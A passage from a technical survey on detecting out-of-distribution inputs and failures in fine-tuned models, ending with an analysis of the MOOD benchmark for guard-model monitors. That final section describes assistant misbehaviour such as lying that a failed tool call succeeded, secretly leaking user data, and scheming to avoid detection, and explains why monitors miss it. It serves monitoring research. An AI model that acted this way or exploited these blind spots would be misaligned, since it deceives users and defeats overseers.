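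This conflict can be avoided, however. *OpenMix* (2023) also trains on outliers, but to improve error detection. Zhu and colleagues measured an AURC of 74 for it on the same CIFAR-100 classifier. Their own method reached 67 without outliers. It looks for "flat minima", which are weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, and they report that it also improves OOD detection. These results suggest that the training objective matters more than whether the developer uses outliers.

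### TrustLoRA

In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang tried to avoid the conflict by training a separate LoRA adapter for each of the two kinds of failure and then merging the adapters. All their experiments are on images.

The first adapter handles covariate shift. For each training image x with label y, a program called AugMix makes two altered copies, x₁ and x₂. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cov}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x);f(x_1);f(x_2)\big)$$

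CE is the cross-entropy, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the original and both altered copies. JS is zero if all three predictions are the same, so including it in the loss trains the model to ignore the alterations. The constant λ sets the weight of the JS term.

The second adapter handles semantic shift through outlier exposure:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sem}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{aux}}),\,U\big)$$

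Here x_aux is an image from an auxiliary set of outliers, and U gives every class the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler term is zero when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

In both adapters, Zhu and Zhang fix A at its random starting values and train only B. They justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, so the projection loses little of what B needs. Freezing A saves computation, and the developer can store the random seed instead of A. On CIFAR-100, it gave a slightly worse AURC than training both matrices, 129.6 against 127.5.

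Freezing A can also make merging exact. Suppose one rank-1 adapter has A = 1 and B = 1, and another has A = −1 and B = −1. Both add BA = 1 to the layer's weight. Averaging the As and Bs separately gives A = 0 and B = 0, so the merged adapter adds 0 instead of 1. If the adapters share a fixed A, averaging their Bs gives exactly the average of the two weight changes.

To merge the adapters, Zhu and Zhang add up the trained changes τ with weights that sum to one:

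$$\tau=(1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{cov}}+\alpha\,\tau_{\text{sem}}$$

They set α to 0.5 and report that values from 0.4 to 0.6 work well. An operator can change α without retraining. The detector's score is the merged model's top probability. Subtracting the second adapter weakens OOD detection but has little effect on error detection.

The main tests mix corrupted images from the familiar classes with images from unfamiliar ones. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with the mildest corruption. The first two AUROC columns cover errors on corrupted images and unfamiliar classes separately, and the last two columns cover both together. AURC is in thousandths.

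| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, errors | AUROC, unfamiliar classes | AUROC, both | AURC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.830 | 163.7 |
| AugMix adapter only | 70.5% | 0.845 | 0.754 | 0.847 | 141.2 |
| Outlier adapter only | 64.0% | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.872 | 147.4 |
| Merged adapters | 70.3% | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.873 | 129.6 |

The merged adapters have the lowest AURC, but they rank errors slightly worse, as measured by AUROC, than the AugMix adapter and ordinary training do. The AugMix adapter mainly makes the classifier more accurate on corrupted images, and the outlier adapter mainly improves the detection of unfamiliar classes. Merging keeps most of both benefits. It barely changes the joint AUROC compared with the outlier adapter alone, so most of its advantage in AURC probably comes from fewer errors.

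OpenMix was the strongest competing method in the main CIFAR-100 comparison, with an AURC of 134.2, but it requires training the whole network from scratch. On CIFAR-10 the difference was even smaller, 28.7 against 29.5. With 200 ImageNet classes and a larger network, the merged adapters scored 159.7, the AugMix adapter 166.5 and the outlier adapter 180.2. Zhu and Zhang give no error bars, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

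They also claim that merging beats training one model on both objectives. Joint training pulls corrupted images towards the known classes and pushes outliers away from them, and they argue that these aims conflict because the two kinds of image overlap. The AURC figures support the claim only for the mildest corruption, where joint training scored 138.9. At the next level of corruption, joint training did better on AURC, with 142.7 against 149.1 for the merged adapters, although the merged adapters still had the higher AUROC. Joint training also updated every weight in the network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single adapter trained on both objectives would do worse than two merged ones.

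### Merged detectors for text

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test on text that merges an adapter for detecting OOD inputs with one for detecting wrong answers. In the closest work, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) train models to mark the erroneous tokens in a solution, and they try merging a detector for mathematics with one for code. Both detectors are meant to find errors, not unfamiliar questions.

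Other researchers have merged guard models. *HM3* (2024) combines text classifiers with different label sets, such as a two-label jailbreak detector and a three-label hate-speech detector. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) combines classifiers that each cover one safety policy and searches for the best merging weights. All of these classifiers sort text by content, so neither paper tests whether merging can reconcile a score for the input with a score for the answer.

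Two results from 2026 suggest that equal weights may not work well in language models. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) used four standard methods to merge a version of Gemma-3-1B that classifies harmful prompts with a version that refuses them, and reported that refusal overwrites recognition. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that LoRA adapters interfere with one another when merged, particularly in the final layers, and concluded that developers cannot assume the adapters' effects add up.

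Part of the TrustLoRA method would be easy to apply to the medical model. Paraphrased questions could replace the altered images, and law questions could serve as outliers, with a target probability of 25% for each answer letter. That target would also teach the model to stop answering law questions it now gets right. A model that writes free-form answers has no short list of options to spread its probability over, so the developer would need a different target, such as a fixed refusal.

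## How the detectors are tested and scored

Nearly all the OOD results above come from the same kind of test. A researcher calls one dataset in-distribution and another OOD, runs the detector on both, and measures how well its scores separate them. The test is easy to run because each input's label comes from its dataset. But it doesn't measure how many bad answers the detector will stop or how many good ones it will block, which is what an operator needs to know.

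### The two-dataset test

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the pattern for these tests. The researcher trains a model on part of the in-distribution dataset, then scores the held-out part alongside inputs from a different dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting the model's errors as a related but separate problem.

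Researchers still use this design. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested a text detector on nine pairs of datasets, for tasks such as detecting toxic comments and misaligned model outputs. On some pairs its false positive rate was zero, which can mean that the detector is very good or that the two datasets are very easy to tell apart.

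The difficulty of a pair depends on what differs between its two sides. In one version of the CLINC150 test, Liu and colleagues split the banking request types, treating half as familiar and the other half as OOD. For example, transfer requests might be familiar and balance requests OOD. Both sides are short requests in the same style, so a detector has to recognise the type of request, which makes the test hard. The boundary is arbitrary, though, since a real bank's assistant would probably handle both kinds of request.

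Tests with news text can be very easy or very hard. Posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection differ from film-review sentences in topic, length and layout, and Mahalanobis distance separates them almost perfectly. A harder test holds out one newsgroup from the same collection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) held out a group about Macintosh hardware, and every detector that used only familiar data had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60.

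The tests on the medical model pair MedMCQA with subjects from MMLU. All the questions have four options, so a detector can't separate the datasets by the number of options, but it could still use question style, which differs because the questions come from different exams. MedMCQA also includes anatomy questions, so an MMLU anatomy question may be in-distribution for the medical model, and a detector that accepts it may be right.

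### Clues from format and length

A detector can score well on a pair of datasets without distinguishing their subjects. Suppose medical questions average 25 words with a standard deviation of 10, and law questions average 85 words with a standard deviation of 25. If both lengths are normally distributed, a detector that only counts words has an AUROC of about 0.99, even though it would accept every short law question and flag every long medical one.

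This problem is worst in far-OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues define near-OOD data as differing from the familiar data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as differing in domain as well. A high score on a far-OOD pair therefore doesn't show which difference the detector used. In Saghir's spam test, one detector did little better than guessing once the messages were matched for length.

A researcher can check for such clues by scoring the same inputs on length alone and reporting that AUROC next to the detector's. If the two are close, the researcher should repeat the test with inputs matched in length and layout.

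### Text the model has already read

A language model may have seen the "OOD" dataset during pretraining. MMLU was public before Llama 2 was released, and film reviews and newsgroup posts are common on the web. Zhang and colleagues argue that the meaning of "in-distribution" should be reconsidered now that researchers fine-tune general models instead of training models from scratch. In most of these tests, OOD means unlike the fine-tuning data, so the results provide little evidence about text that is new to the model as a whole.

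Memorised test questions can also distort the scores. Suppose the original model assigns a log-likelihood of −30 to a law question it has memorised and −80 to a new one of the same length. If the medical adapter lowers both by 2, a perplexity detector will rate the memorised question as far more familiar, although both are equally far from the medical training data. The likelihood ratio gives them the same score. A test made up mostly of memorised questions would therefore underestimate how well perplexity detects new ones.

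Few developers publish their full training data, so an outside researcher usually can't rule out that the model was trained on the test data. Private records and questions written after the model's training ended are safer tests.

### Training data labelled as OOD

Researchers can also make a pair invalid by mistake. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, which the test labelled as OOD. But the model had trained on memos, and the data used to fit the detector also included them. The detector correctly scored memos as typical, and the test counted this as a failure.

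The AUROC was 0.911 when memos were removed from the training data and the models were retrained. It was 0.936 without retraining when the test instead used a type of document that the original model had never seen.

To check for this mistake, Balachandran proposes training a linear classifier on labelled data to separate the supposed OOD class from the familiar ones. A class from the training data is usually easy to separate because the model has learned to recognise it. If the classifier is almost perfect but no detector fitted only to familiar data reaches an AUROC of 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the familiar data.

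In a controlled test on image models, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It then flagged only one of 24 standard image pairs, and that pair is simply hard. The mistake therefore seems uncommon in standard image tests, but one independent researcher did this work, and the audit did not cover text.

Familiar material can also leak into the OOD test set. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) examines the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Balachandran's summary of the paper, more than half the images in some of these sets show objects from the familiar classes.

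### Dataset labels and failures

Even a clean pair labels inputs by source, but the operator needs to know whether the model's answers are right. Suppose the medical model answers 70 of 100 clinical-knowledge questions correctly, and a detector flags 80 of the 100 regardless of which answers are wrong. All 100 questions are labeled out-of-distribution, so the detector's recall on the benchmark is 80%. But about 56 of the 80 flagged questions were answered correctly. For detecting wrong answers, the detector's recall and false alarm rate are both about 80%, which is no better than flagging at random.

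In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as the OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of MultiNLI pairs, scores based on the model's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs, so they were no better than chance at telling the two datasets apart. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so an operator would want the detector to accept those pairs if BART classifies them correctly.

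Conversely, when a detector flags a wrong answer to a familiar input, such as the nerve question, the test counts a false alarm even though the flag is a useful warning. This can change which method scores better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared a classifier's top probability with GradNorm, a score based on gradients. The top probability's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all familiar images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector it tested on images separated OOD inputs from correctly classified familiar ones much better than from misclassified ones.

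### Whether OOD scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better datasets would not be enough. A distance score measures whether an input produces unusual activations, and an uncertainty score measures whether the model's choice of label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input is more likely to have come from a different source.

In one of their examples, familiar inputs cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 are equally likely under the familiar source, so a detector that uses only familiar data gives them the same score. But the unfamiliar source is about seven times as likely as the familiar one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. A detector needs some information about the unfamiliar inputs to tell these points apart.

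They found the same problem in the activations of image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Training a classifier with an extra "anything else" class had a similar limit. A model trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did not reliably recognise hamsters and mice.

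Balachandran calls this critique complementary to his own because fixing the test removes the leak but leaves a gap between detectors trained with OOD labels and those trained without them. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier trained with these labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without them closed the gap. The *SCOPE* results fit the same pattern, since a classifier trained on labelled examples did far better than distance-based detection on bank customers' questions.

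Li, Lu and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong for language models. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, some of which were trained on only two or three classes and didn't need to represent anything else to do the task. A language model's general training gives it much richer features, and the distance scores do separate law from medicine. Scale does not remove the problem entirely. In their tests, any method based on the features of even the largest image model would have had an error of over 5%. The critique is more convincing as a warning about generalising from one pair to another. A near-perfect score on law is weak evidence that the detector will catch nutrition questions or other untested kinds of question.

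They also question whether detection is always the right goal. A hospital, for example, would rather have a model that can answer a question phrased in a patient's words than a detector that flags the question. Training on outliers can reduce a model's ability to handle such variation. In their image test, it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.

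### Setting a threshold on familiar data

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one, and the operator usually has to set it without examples of what will go wrong. A hospital could do this as *SCOPE* does, by scoring 1,000 ordinary medical questions kept out of training and choosing the threshold that flags 5% of them. The 5% rate is measured over all of these questions, including those the model gets wrong, so the hospital would have to grade the answers to find the false alarm rate among correct ones.

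The standard error of a 5% rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 questions and about 0.7 with 1,000. If the target rate is 1%, a threshold based on 100 questions depends almost entirely on the one or two most unusual questions.

This procedure fixes the false alarm rate for inputs like those 1,000 questions, but recall depends on the inputs that arrive later. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a Mahalanobis threshold set this way caught nearly all the law questions and about a quarter of the anatomy questions.

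A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at such a threshold. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for frozen LLaMA models on travel requests, with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar requests. They call the last column a false alarm rate because they treat familiar requests as the positive class.

| Model size and score | AUROC | Unfamiliar requests missed |
|---|---|---|
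| 13 billion, cosine distance | 0.922 | 73% |
| 30 billion, Mahalanobis distance | 0.926 | 46% |
| 13 billion, Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 49% |
| 65 billion, cosine distance | 0.976 | 8% |

The first two detectors have almost the same AUROC, but one catches 27% of unfamiliar requests and the other 54%. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.922 would have caught about 64%.

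In an extreme case, suppose 92 of 100 familiar requests score lower than every unfamiliar one, and the other eight score higher than every unfamiliar one. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only five familiar requests will flag five of those eight and no unfamiliar requests. A few oddly worded but legitimate requests can therefore make a detector useless at the thresholds an operator would use, while barely affecting its AUROC.

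### When failures are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs lead to failures, and the operator can choose between two thresholds for the same detector.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: 45% recall, 1% false alarm rate | 45 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45 of 144 (31%) |
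| Low: 55% recall, 5% false alarm rate | 55 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 55 of 550 (10%) |

The lower threshold catches ten more failures but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 40 for each extra failure. If a doctor needs three minutes to check each flag, the total checking time rises from about 7 hours to more than 27. That may be worthwhile if a missed failure could injure a patient, but the doctor may stop taking the flags seriously when nine out of ten are wrong.

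Most benchmarks contain far more bad cases than this. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), for example, tests image classifiers on equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs and counts every OOD input as a failure. If half of the 10,000 inputs were failures, 98% of flags would be correct at the first threshold and 92% at the second. Operators therefore have to recalculate precision from a balanced test using the failure rate they expect.

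### Scoring both tasks together

Some researchers have tried to replace separate tests with a joint one. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each input an OOD score and a confidence score, and accept it only if both pass their thresholds. Precision is then the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly answered, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly. (This is recall of good answers, whereas elsewhere the term refers to bad cases.)

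Suppose a test has 100 medical and 100 law questions, and the system accepts 60 right medical answers, 10 wrong medical answers and 5 law answers. Precision is 60/75, or 0.80, and recall is 60/100, or 0.60. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.69. Li, Sha and colleagues report the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds and call it DS-F1.

On image benchmarks, adding an OOD score to the classifier's top probability helped considerably with far-OOD inputs but only slightly with near-OOD ones. Two features of DS-F1 favor the method. Using two scores can never lower DS-F1, because the search can set either threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The search also uses the test labels, which an operator would not have. The metric counts every accepted law answer as a failure, even a correct one, so it can't show whether the detector was right to accept a given answer.

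### What a sound test should report

The most useful results are the share of failures caught and the share of acceptable answers flagged, both measured at a threshold chosen before the test. A researcher should say which cases went into each rate and how many there were. If a detector flags none of 100 acceptable answers, its true false alarm rate could still be about 3%.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of shift, because an average over law, nutrition and reworded medical questions depends on how many of each the test contains. The OpenBookQA tests separate small shifts from large ones, though mainly to measure calibration. Yang and colleagues also describe label shift, which these tests rarely cover. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. For example, a flu epidemic would change the mix of diagnoses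 at a hospital. No single question would look unusual, but a threshold chosen for the old mix could give different error rates.

Repeated training runs show how much the results depend on chance. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, while Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used few. Each run should include retraining the adapter and resetting the threshold, since both can change the error rates. The spread between runs matters as much as the average, because an operator will deploy the result of only one run.

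Finally, the test should grade the model's answers to unfamiliar questions and report how often the detector flags correct answers. The figures below, for a distance detector on the medical model, are invented.

| Questions | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 7% | 4% |
| Medical, in patients' words | 18% | 15% |
| Nutrition | 38% | 34% |
| Law | 97% | 96% |

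This detector would get an excellent score on a standard test on medicine and law. The table shows that it recognises law questions but barely distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. That is acceptable to a hospital that wants no law questions answered. But the hospital may want correct answers to nutrition questions, and there the detector would block a third of the correct answers and let through most of the wrong ones.

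## Tests on misbehaviour the monitor was never trained on

An operator may also want to catch unsafe behaviour, such as an assistant lying to its user. The usual tool is a guard model, which scores how unsafe a conversation is. Developers train guards on labelled examples, so a guard may miss kinds of misbehaviour that those examples leave out. Suppose a hospital's assistant gets an error when it tries to book an appointment, but tells the patient that the appointment is booked. A guard trained on insults and dangerous instructions could easily score this polite exchange as safe. An OOD detector might still flag it if the training data contained no failed bookings.

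*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Adding an OOD detector helped the guard catch more jailbreaks and scheming, but barely helped it catch lies like the one about the appointment.

### Making the misbehaviour new

Developers train their guards on very large safety datasets, so it is hard to find misbehaviour that is new to an existing guard. Any new example would work as a test only briefly, because developers would soon add it to their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven known kinds of failure, which they then used as tests. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies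 with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was.

| Test set | Conversations | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Answers harmful requests disguised by codes, fiction or irrelevant detail |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed tool call worked |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send user data to outsiders |
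| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with security flaws |
| Scheming | 1,006 | Plans to cause harm and to avoid detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions |

The first four sets have unusual prompts. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies.

All seven are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data of the underlying models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, probably included text about jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard learns what counts as unsafe mainly from fine-tuning, and the guards' low recall on several of the sets supports this claim.

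To check whether the test failures also appeared in the guard's training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge whether sampled conversations matched a description of each failure. In every test set, at least 92.8% of conversations matched. In the training data, the share was below 1% for four of the seven failures, but 1.4% for missing tools, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge, but the mistakes they print are all test conversations that the judge failed to match, which is the opposite error. The guard also does best on the controlling replies, so it may have seen some similar ones in training. Training and test conversations overlap in length and reading difficulty, so neither feature is enough to tell them apart.

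### Adding an OOD score to the guard

The guards are detector adapters that Feng and colleagues trained using rank-64 LoRA and an added classifier that outputs the guard's score. They tried two main OOD scores. One is perplexity under a second LoRA adapter, trained to predict the safe conversations. The other is Mahalanobis distance from the safe conversations, measured on the guard's last-layer activations instead of Ax. Only perplexity needs an extra forward pass, because the guard already computes the activations used for the distance.

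The combined score is a weighted sum, much like the rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight λ has to be chosen without any examples of the new misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues use the largest λ that does not lower recall, at a 1% false alarm rate, on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The invented scores below show how this limits λ. In each of the last three columns, the operator flags every conversation that scores higher than both safe ones.

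| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, odd wording | −4 | 75 | −4 | 3.5 | 71 |
| Safe, sensitive subject | −1 | 60 | −1 | 5 | 59 |
| Unsafe, familiar kind | 3 | 62 | 3 | 9.2 | 65 |
| Unsafe, new kind | −3 | 90 | −3 | 6 | 87 |

The guard alone (λ = 0) catches only the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. With λ = 0.1, the sum also catches the unfamiliar kind. With λ = 1, distance dominates the sum, and the familiar kind scores lower than a safe conversation with odd wording, so the rule would exclude this value.

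### Recall at a 1% false alarm rate

The table gives recall, in percent, for guards based on Gemma 2 9B. The threshold flags 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so its value depends on about 22 conversations.

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
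| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of these seven | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages include an eighth set, familiar unsafe conversations. Every method in the table catches 90% or 91% of these. Excluding that set lowers every method's average recall but slightly increases the gain from adding both OOD scores, from about seven percentage points to eight.

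The gain also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, adding both scores raises the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises it from 44.1% to 56.3%. The guard alone at 2% does about as well as the guard with Mahalanobis distance at 1%, so an operator who can review twice as many false alarms could get a similar benefit without an OOD detector.

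The five-guard ensemble uses the highest of its members' scores, in the hope that at least one guard will react to something new. Feng and colleagues found that the guards' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise too.

They also fine-tuned models to follow general instructions, then prompted them to rate from 0 to 100 how well each conversation complied with a set of written rules. The published average was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the other five models. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be very low too. If more than 1% of safe conversations had received the worst possible rating, no threshold could have flagged anything without exceeding the allowed false alarm rate.

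Although Feng and colleagues chose λ without OOD data, they seem to have chosen the version of Mahalanobis distance by its results on the test sets. They compared six versions, using activations from either the pretrained model or the guard, and taking the last token, the average over tokens or the maximum. The guard's last token gave 44.8%, while the other five versions gave 39.3% to 40.6%, hardly better than the guard alone. But the chosen version improved on the guard for all six models they tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of one model.

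The last token probably works best because the guard's classifier reads only that token, so training shapes its activations most directly, and because it is the only token whose activations can depend on the whole conversation. Salimbeni and colleagues average their LoRA embeddings over all tokens. That may be fine for a short exam question, but this comparison suggests it could work poorly for long conversations.

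### Why deceptive tool use and insecure code go undetected

No method trained on the restricted data reaches 20% recall on missing tools, hidden tool calls or insecure code. The highest recall is 14.7%, from the prompted model on hidden tool calls.

Averaging is part of the problem for perplexity. Sycophantic replies contain unusual flattery throughout, so many of their tokens have a low probability. In a conversation about a failed booking, perhaps only the final claim of success is unusual. Suppose −log p normally averages 1 per token. If 10 of the conversation's 300 tokens are at 6, its average rises only to 1.17. If 60 of the 100 tokens in a sycophantic reply are at 3, the average rises to 2.2. Scoring short stretches of text separately would avoid this dilution, but it would also give a long safe conversation more chances to trigger a false alarm.

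Dilution explains why perplexity doesn't help, but not why adding it to the guard lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. Conversations with hidden tool calls probably have lower perplexity than ordinary ones, because tool descriptions follow a rigid, repetitive format. The likelihood ratio would correct for text that is predictable even with the adapter off. Feng and colleagues could have computed it, since they trained their perplexity adapter on a frozen model, but they did not test it.

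Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness because it can only detect differences that the guard's activations represent. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a Qwen2.5-32B guard in two dimensions, conversations of the kinds it had trained on lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, even though the guard had not trained on them. A guard can learn to separate safe from unsafe conversations without representing other differences, so its activations may not record them. If none of the training examples depended on whether the assistant reported a tool's result honestly, an honest report and a lie could produce nearly the same activations, and no distance computed from those activations could separate the two.

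Conversations with deceptive tool use and insecure code lay farther from the line. Feng and colleagues say that Mahalanobis distance helped most on such sets, but they measure the gain relative to the guard's recall, which was close to zero. In percentage points, the sets farthest from the line gained the least. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, which they plot as an infinite improvement, and from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks.

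Adding the two scores together may be partly responsible. Feng and colleagues describe a guard whose training examples of tool calls were all successful and labelled "safe", so it treats any tool call as safe. Its score for the failed booking would be strongly negative, and adding a moderately high distance might not bring the total above the threshold. A separate threshold for distance would match their original idea, which was to flag a conversation if either detector flags it, but the two detectors would have to share the 1% of false alarms.

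### False alarms on harmless novelty

An OOD detector should also flag unfamiliar conversations even if they are harmless. To test this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. At the same thresholds as before, the guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

Suppose a hospital's assistant has 10,000 harmless conversations, 200 of them in Swahili. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor would flag about 197 of the Swahili conversations and 98 of the others. The false alarm rate would be 1% on familiar conversations but about 3% overall, and nearly every patient who wrote in Swahili would trigger a review.

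After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance score, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few conversations can have a large effect because they change the covariance matrix used to calculate the distance. Suppose the detector uses 40,000 conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 80 units from the mean in that direction. This adds 80², or 6,400, to their squared distance. Including 20 of them raises the variance to about 4.2, which reduces the contribution to about 1,500.

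Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. The result supports this for a kind of novelty that has already appeared and will recur. A hospital could wait for the first flags, have someone who reads Swahili check 20 of them and update the detector. But it would have to repeat this for every new language or document format, and it could not prepare for novelty it had not thought of. Even after the repair, the false-alarm rate for Swahili is more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations.

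The repair would also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so the guard would have less help catching them. MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it does not measure this effect.

### Larger models and more varied training data

A developer could instead try using a larger model for the guard. The table gives the published average recall in percent, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

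| Model | Guard | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

With Qwen2.5, recall rises with model size for every method in the table. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest model with both OOD scores (36.7%) matches or beats a guard about 20 times larger (36.0%). This small gap comes largely from scheming, where the small model detects 43.3% of cases and the large guard 24.8%. On controlling replies, the large guard has much higher recall, at 86.3% against 74.2%.

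With Gemma 2, the combined methods perform worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suggest that the largest model trained poorly because they used the same settings for every size, but the 27B guard is the best of the three when used alone. Another possibility is that their rule chose a very small λ for this model. The familiar unsafe set has 784 conversations, so losing a single one is enough to rule out a larger λ. A very small λ would explain why adding both scores to the 27B guard barely changes its recall on most of the test sets.

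Another remedy is to train on more varied data. Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus six of the seven test sets, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each set. On Gemma 2 9B, recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, on hidden tool calls from 3% to 41% and on missing tools from 1% to 31%. On insecure code it rose only from 0% to 2%. Average recall over the seven sets was 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard with both OOD scores.

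Some of this improvement comes from similarity between the sets, since training a guard on hidden tool calls also helps it detect missing tools. To separate this from the benefit of variety, the researchers also trained guards on the original data plus one extra set each, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, the single guard with varied training clearly beat these six combined on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). It did slightly better on missing tools and insecure code and slightly worse on the remaining sets, with the largest gap on jailbreaks (61% against 69%). Results also varied between models, and with Qwen2.5 32B, recall on hidden tool calls was 0.5% after varied training.

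Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied training helps only with some kinds of failure. However, their comparison is somewhat unfair to varied training, because each of the six guards has its own 1% threshold. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. Feng and colleagues also did not test whether OOD scores would still help a guard with more varied training, which is what most developers have.

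### Fitting a detector to safe text alone

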